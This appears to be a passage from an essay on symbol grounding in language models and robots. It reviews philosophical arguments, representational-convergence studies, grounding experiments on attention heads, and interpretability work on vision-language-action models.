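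In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad says we learn some categories directly, by trial and error with correction, and can then learn others from definitions. Studies of dictionaries suggest that as few as 1,000 directly learned words might be enough to define the rest. A language model has learned no words directly, so it has nothing to build definitions on. Harnad calls its performance "cheating" because it relies on an enormous amount of text written by people whose words were already grounded.

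Harnad adds that the source of a definition need not be grounded, as long as the learner is. A dictionary can teach you what a zebra is, and so can a language model. Similarly, in interpretability, a person who reads the label "spider" already knows what spiders are, so the label can be useful even if the model is not grounded. But the labeled state must correlate reliably with spiders.

In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, Harnad dismisses "hybrid" systems and says that anything short of full human ability in a machine is only a fragment. This standard seems too strict given his own view that people learn categories one at a time. A robot that had learned to find, grasp and fill cups would seem to have grounded "cup", even if it lacked other human abilities.

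### Getting round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways for a person to get from a question to claims about the world. The person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or prompt a model and interpret its output. People also have direct experience of the world, which the model lacks at every stage.

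They call a model's answer sound if every claim in it is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from the reliable texts. For a situation *h*:

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Air Canada's chatbot broke this rule when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. The chatbot would have broken the rule even if it had also stated the real policy, because one false claim is enough. The rule can also count a true answer as a failure. For example, the payments company Klarna had a support chatbot that could write correct Python code, which its customer service documents didn't cover.

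The rule therefore tests agreement with a chosen body of text. If all the reliable texts stated that spiders have ten legs, a model that repeated this would count as sound. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is human output, not the truth. They argue separately, about grounding, that a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France but doesn't learn that Paris is the capital.

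They don't think cameras would help much. A picture file is another representation that people made, and a robot processes sensor data without experiencing the world as people do. The same argument may apply to people, because a human brain also works on signals from the eyes and hands. They need to explain what experience adds to those signals, and their main answer is that it is rich and embodied. Harnad, who agrees with them about language models, finds their idea of experience "a pale abstraction". He thinks the ability to act on things is what matters, and a robot might have that without feeling anything.

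### States with a history

The most developed case for the other side is by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They begin by separating five things that people call grounding. An internal state for "dog" might have links to:

- actual dogs
- the system's own sensory states, such as an image of a dog
- other words, such as "pet" and "furry"
- what another speaker means by "dog"
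- facts about dogs in a database

Every link except the one to actual dogs connects one representation to another, so those links can't explain how any representation came to be about the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts this step but argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

The version published in 2026 gives two conditions for a state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have acquired the function of carrying this information through a history of selection. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't represent or misrepresent fire, because it wasn't selected for that function. Some neurons in the visual part of the brain carry information about edges, and evolution kept them because they do. If one of them becomes active where there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

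Language models could meet the information condition indirectly. People write about spiders partly because they have seen them, so text carries information about spiders. The chain is long, but so is the one that connects most people to quarks or ancient cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière think models can meet the selection condition when developers train them further to give accurate answers. This training preserves states because the information they carry helps the model answer correctly. They also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction might be enough in narrow domains. For example, a network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the pieces, because those states improve its predictions.

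On this account, the model that says spiders have ten legs is wrong about spiders, which is how most people would describe it. But the selection condition is less secure than it looks, because if the people who grade answers also believe spiders have ten legs, further training rewards the false answer. Such training ties the model to the graders' beliefs, and so to the world only as well as the graders have checked those beliefs. The link to the world is much more direct when a program can test the answer, for example by running the code the model wrote.

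Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised *The Vector Grounding Problem* for the Brains Blog. A reader of the summary objects that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple industrial controller because they guide successful behaviour. Perhaps the controller does represent things, in a minimal way. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that states can be about things, and deny that this requires a mind or understanding. Floridi and colleagues object that any link between a model's states and the world is borrowed from the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models differ substantially from the biological case in depending entirely on other people's contact with the world.

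The Brains Blog summary also raises the possibility that a state could meet both conditions and still stand for something that no human concept matches, since models learn under unusual pressures. This matters more for interpretability, because it means that solving the grounding problem wouldn't make a network readable.

### Do words and pictures lead to the same structure?

Text might also tie a model to the world by giving it the same structure that perception would. GPT-3 showed some signs of this with colours. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick gave it a few colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for them. It then predicted the codes for other colour names well, so its colour words seemed to be related to one another in roughly the same way as the colours themselves.

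In 2024, Huh and colleagues generalised this idea in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They predicted that as networks get larger and learn from more data, they converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, pictures or sound.

A common test compares neighbours in a vision model and a language model. For each of 1,000 captioned pictures, researchers find the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. If the two lists share three items, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

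Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review the evidence in favour. In one experiment, Schnaus and colleagues tried to match categories of pictures to their names using only the distances between representations within a vision model and within a language model, without any examples of correct pairs. In a small test with ten categories, they matched up to 100% of them correctly. A picture classifier built this way was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

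Most of the newer studies find a weaker form of convergence:

- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, and corrected for scores that are high for statistical reasons. Much of the apparent agreement in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.
- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that the trend towards convergence in larger models weakens if the models also have to agree on distances.
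- *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that recent language models have stopped becoming more like vision models.
- *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend does continue in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) are the most pessimistic. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, they report that no linear mapping aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this mismatch to the data, so they don't expect larger models to fix it. The mismatch also seems to hurt performance, since vision-language models whose two kinds of representation matched better made fewer mistakes on tasks that are easy for people.

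An example from *Back into Plato's Cave* suggests what text leaves out. A vision model may match a picture of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same make and model in any pose. Captions seldom mention a car's exact angle. The angle hardly matters to someone asking about cars, but a robot arm needs it to open the car's door.

Even perfect agreement between two models would leave some doubt about whether their states are tied to the world, because both could have learned the same human habits. People take the pictures and write the captions, and Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure might partly reflect human brains and life on Earth.

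### Two tokens for every word

Wu, Ma and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to connect words with a scene without being explicitly trained to (*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, 2025). They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother".

They gave each word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To an untrained network, the scene token for "book" and the speech token for "book" are as unrelated as "book" and "giraffe". The researchers trained small networks from scratch to predict the next token, then tested them like this:

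1. Describe a scene, such as a child asking for a new book, using scene tokens.
2. Start a spoken sentence, such as "I love this", using speech tokens.
3. Measure how strongly the network expects the speech token for "book".
4. Replace the scene token for "book" with one for another object, such as "toy", and measure again.

They measured expectation by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a word. The main score is the average drop in surprisal when the scene matches:

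$$G = \text{average of } \big[-\log P(\text{word} \mid \text{other scene}) + \log P(\text{word} \mid \text{matching scene})\big]$$

If the network gives "book" a probability of 2% after the matching scene and 0.5% after another, the drop is ln 4, or about 1.39. The team averaged this over 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and 99 wrong objects for each context.

In transformers, surprisal kept falling for matching scenes but soon levelled off for scenes that didn't match. The same happened in Mamba-2, a newer alternative to the transformer, but not in LSTMs, an older design that can't look up an earlier word by its content.

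The networks apparently began by learning which tokens tend to occur near each other, then learned something more general. Early in training, this co-occurrence explained much of the difference between words. Later it explained less, while the scene's effect on the prediction kept growing.

Wu's team traced the link to particular attention heads. They called a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its measured influence ran from the scene word to the position just before the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, a 12-layer transformer used about seven of these heads per example, mostly around layers 7 and 8. Other heads, in layers 3 and 4, gathered information into the scene word. The researchers switched off each kind and compared the result with switching off the same number of random heads:

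| Heads switched off | Surprisal | Surprisal with random heads off instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | – |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |
| Gather heads | 4.69 | 4.79 |

Calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right word falls from about 0.8% to 0.4% when the aggregate heads are removed, but removing the gather heads does no harm.

This is good evidence that the network learned to connect the two sets of tokens, but weaker evidence of a link to the world, because the scene notes are also words that people wrote. Wu and colleagues accept that this part of their study could count as research on how networks connect symbols with each other.

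They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs. A vision network trained without text turned each photograph into vectors, which replaced the scene tokens. For the mismatched scenes, an image generator painted over the object. The matching photograph still helped, but less than the written notes had. After 300,000 training steps, about 34 heads drew at least 70% of their influence from the part of the photograph showing the object. Switching off these heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

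Earlier in the same training, after 20,000 steps, about 32 heads already fitted the definition, but switching them off did no more harm than switching off random heads (9.96 against 9.95). Someone who looked only at where the heads got their information would have called them grounding heads too early.

Floridi and colleagues reply that a photograph is also a representation, so the network has only learned a pattern between two kinds of human-made data. They may be right about where meaning comes from, but the experiment tested only whether the network's word depends on what is in the picture. It does, whereas no camera image could have changed Shakey's PUSHABLE(BOX3). The result covers only nouns for ordinary objects, in small networks that receive a picture with each question. The experimenters found heads that behaved similarly in the full-sized vision-language model LLaVA but didn't systematically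 test switching them off. Models trained only on text receive no pictures, so the result doesn't cover them.

### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model controls a robot with the same kind of network that predicts text. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. At each moment it works roughly like this:

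1. The camera takes a picture, and the model divides it into patches and turns each patch into a vector.
2. The model also turns each word of the instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into a vector. Many models add the current positions of the robot's joints.
3. The layers of the network combine these vectors, so that the word "cup" can affect what the model does with the patches that show a cup.
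4. The model produces a short movement for the arm and gripper.
5. The robot moves, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats.

Some models output movements as tokens. If a robot's hand can move up to 1 centimetre either way in one step, and the model has 200 tokens for that range, each token covers a tenth of a millimetre. Other models, such as the π models from Physical Intelligence, have a separate part that turns random numbers into a smooth series of movements over several passes.

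Coelho Mollo and Millière consider these robots more interesting than a language model that sends commands to a separate controller, because training shapes the robots' perception and action together. They think training preserves some internal states because those states help the robot get the right result in the world. But if the network is trained only to copy recorded movements, it is rewarded for matching the recording, whether or not the cup ends up on the plate.

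*The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a thought experiment in which implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict these recordings. The network would connect words to sights and movements in great detail, but it would have learned only from recordings of other people's contact with the world. A robot that learns by copying is in much the same position until it starts to learn from its own successes and failures.

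### Steering a robot arm by a word

Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, and researchers can compare that vector with the model's vocabulary. Häon and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, did this with models that control robots. They looked for neurons whose vectors pointed towards words for speed or direction, such as "slow" or "up", and held those neurons at a chosen value while the robot worked. This changed how the arm moved in simulation and on a physical robot.

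This is one of the more interesting results for anyone who doubts that readable states have much to do with the world. The words came from training on text, but the effect was a measurable movement. McDermott's renaming test also applies here, since an observer who had never seen the label "slow" could recover it by timing the arm.

Holding a neuron at a high value tests only its effect, which is one of the two conditions that Ronge and colleagues use for a label. To find out whether the neuron also tracks speed, researchers would have to record its activity while the arm moves quickly and slowly without this intervention.

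Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders on the networks that control these robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the network spreads information such as the gripper's next action across several of the numbers in a layer.

The method has already failed in one instructive way when applied to robots. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), Grant and colleagues studied five of these models. When they averaged the activations over all input positions, they lost information the robot needed to act, even though the reconstruction scores were high. Suppose a feature for "cup" has strength 6 at a patch on the left and 0 at a patch on the right. The average is 3. It would also be 3 if the cup were on the right, so the average shows that there is a cup, which is enough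 for a caption, but not where to reach.

It is also unclear how much these robots rely on the instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* says that no earlier study had systematically traced how changes in wording affect the robots' internal computation. The robots could be using something like the digit network's reasoning shortcuts. If every training scene with a cup came with the instruction to pick up the cup, a robot could ignore the words and still appear to follow them. An observer might even find a readable "cup" state inside it that had nothing to do with the word it was given. Asking for the spoon in the same scene would show that the robot was ignoring the instruction.

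### What has changed since Shakey's predicates

SRI's programmers chose the categories BOX and PUSHABLE before Shakey had sensed anything. Nobody gives a language model a list of internal categories, but it learns from text full of human categories and has to produce words from the same vocabulary. It would be surprising if none of its states matched those categories. Finding readable states in a language model is therefore weaker evidence that human categories suit competent systems in general than finding human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game.

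The biggest difference between Shakey's symbols and a language model's states is probably how many uses each has. Shakey used PUSHABLE in a handful of operators, so a wrong entry could go unnoticed until the robot tried to push something. A language model uses its "spider" state to answer questions about legs, webs, poison and horror films, in many languages. If that state confused spiders with ants, many of those answers would be wrong. Extra sums removed the digit network's wrong assignments for the same reason. But the language model's uses are all in text, so they can't expose a mistake that all the texts share. A robot's network deals with real objects, but usually in far fewer tasks, so its link between words and movements is less constrained than its link between words and other words.

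Language models and robots also differ in how they are corrected. Shakey's camera could correct the recorded position of a box, but a programmer had to correct the routine that recognised boxes. A language model's stored answers are corrected during training and stay fixed afterwards. If a country elects a new prime minister the day after training ends, the stored answer becomes outdated, like a database entry for a box that someone has carried away, and the model needs newer text from a user or a search tool to give the right one. A robot with a vision-language-action model gets a new picture at every step, so it can detect that somebody has moved a cup. This is close to what Brooks wanted when he said that the world is its own best model.

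A new picture doesn't correct a mistaken category, however. Suppose a robot learned from recordings in which the arm moved slowly only around glass. The state that researchers label "slow" might then stand for "near something fragile". Turning it up would still slow the arm, and it would be active during every slow movement in those recordings, so the mistake would show only when somebody asked the robot to move a sponge slowly.
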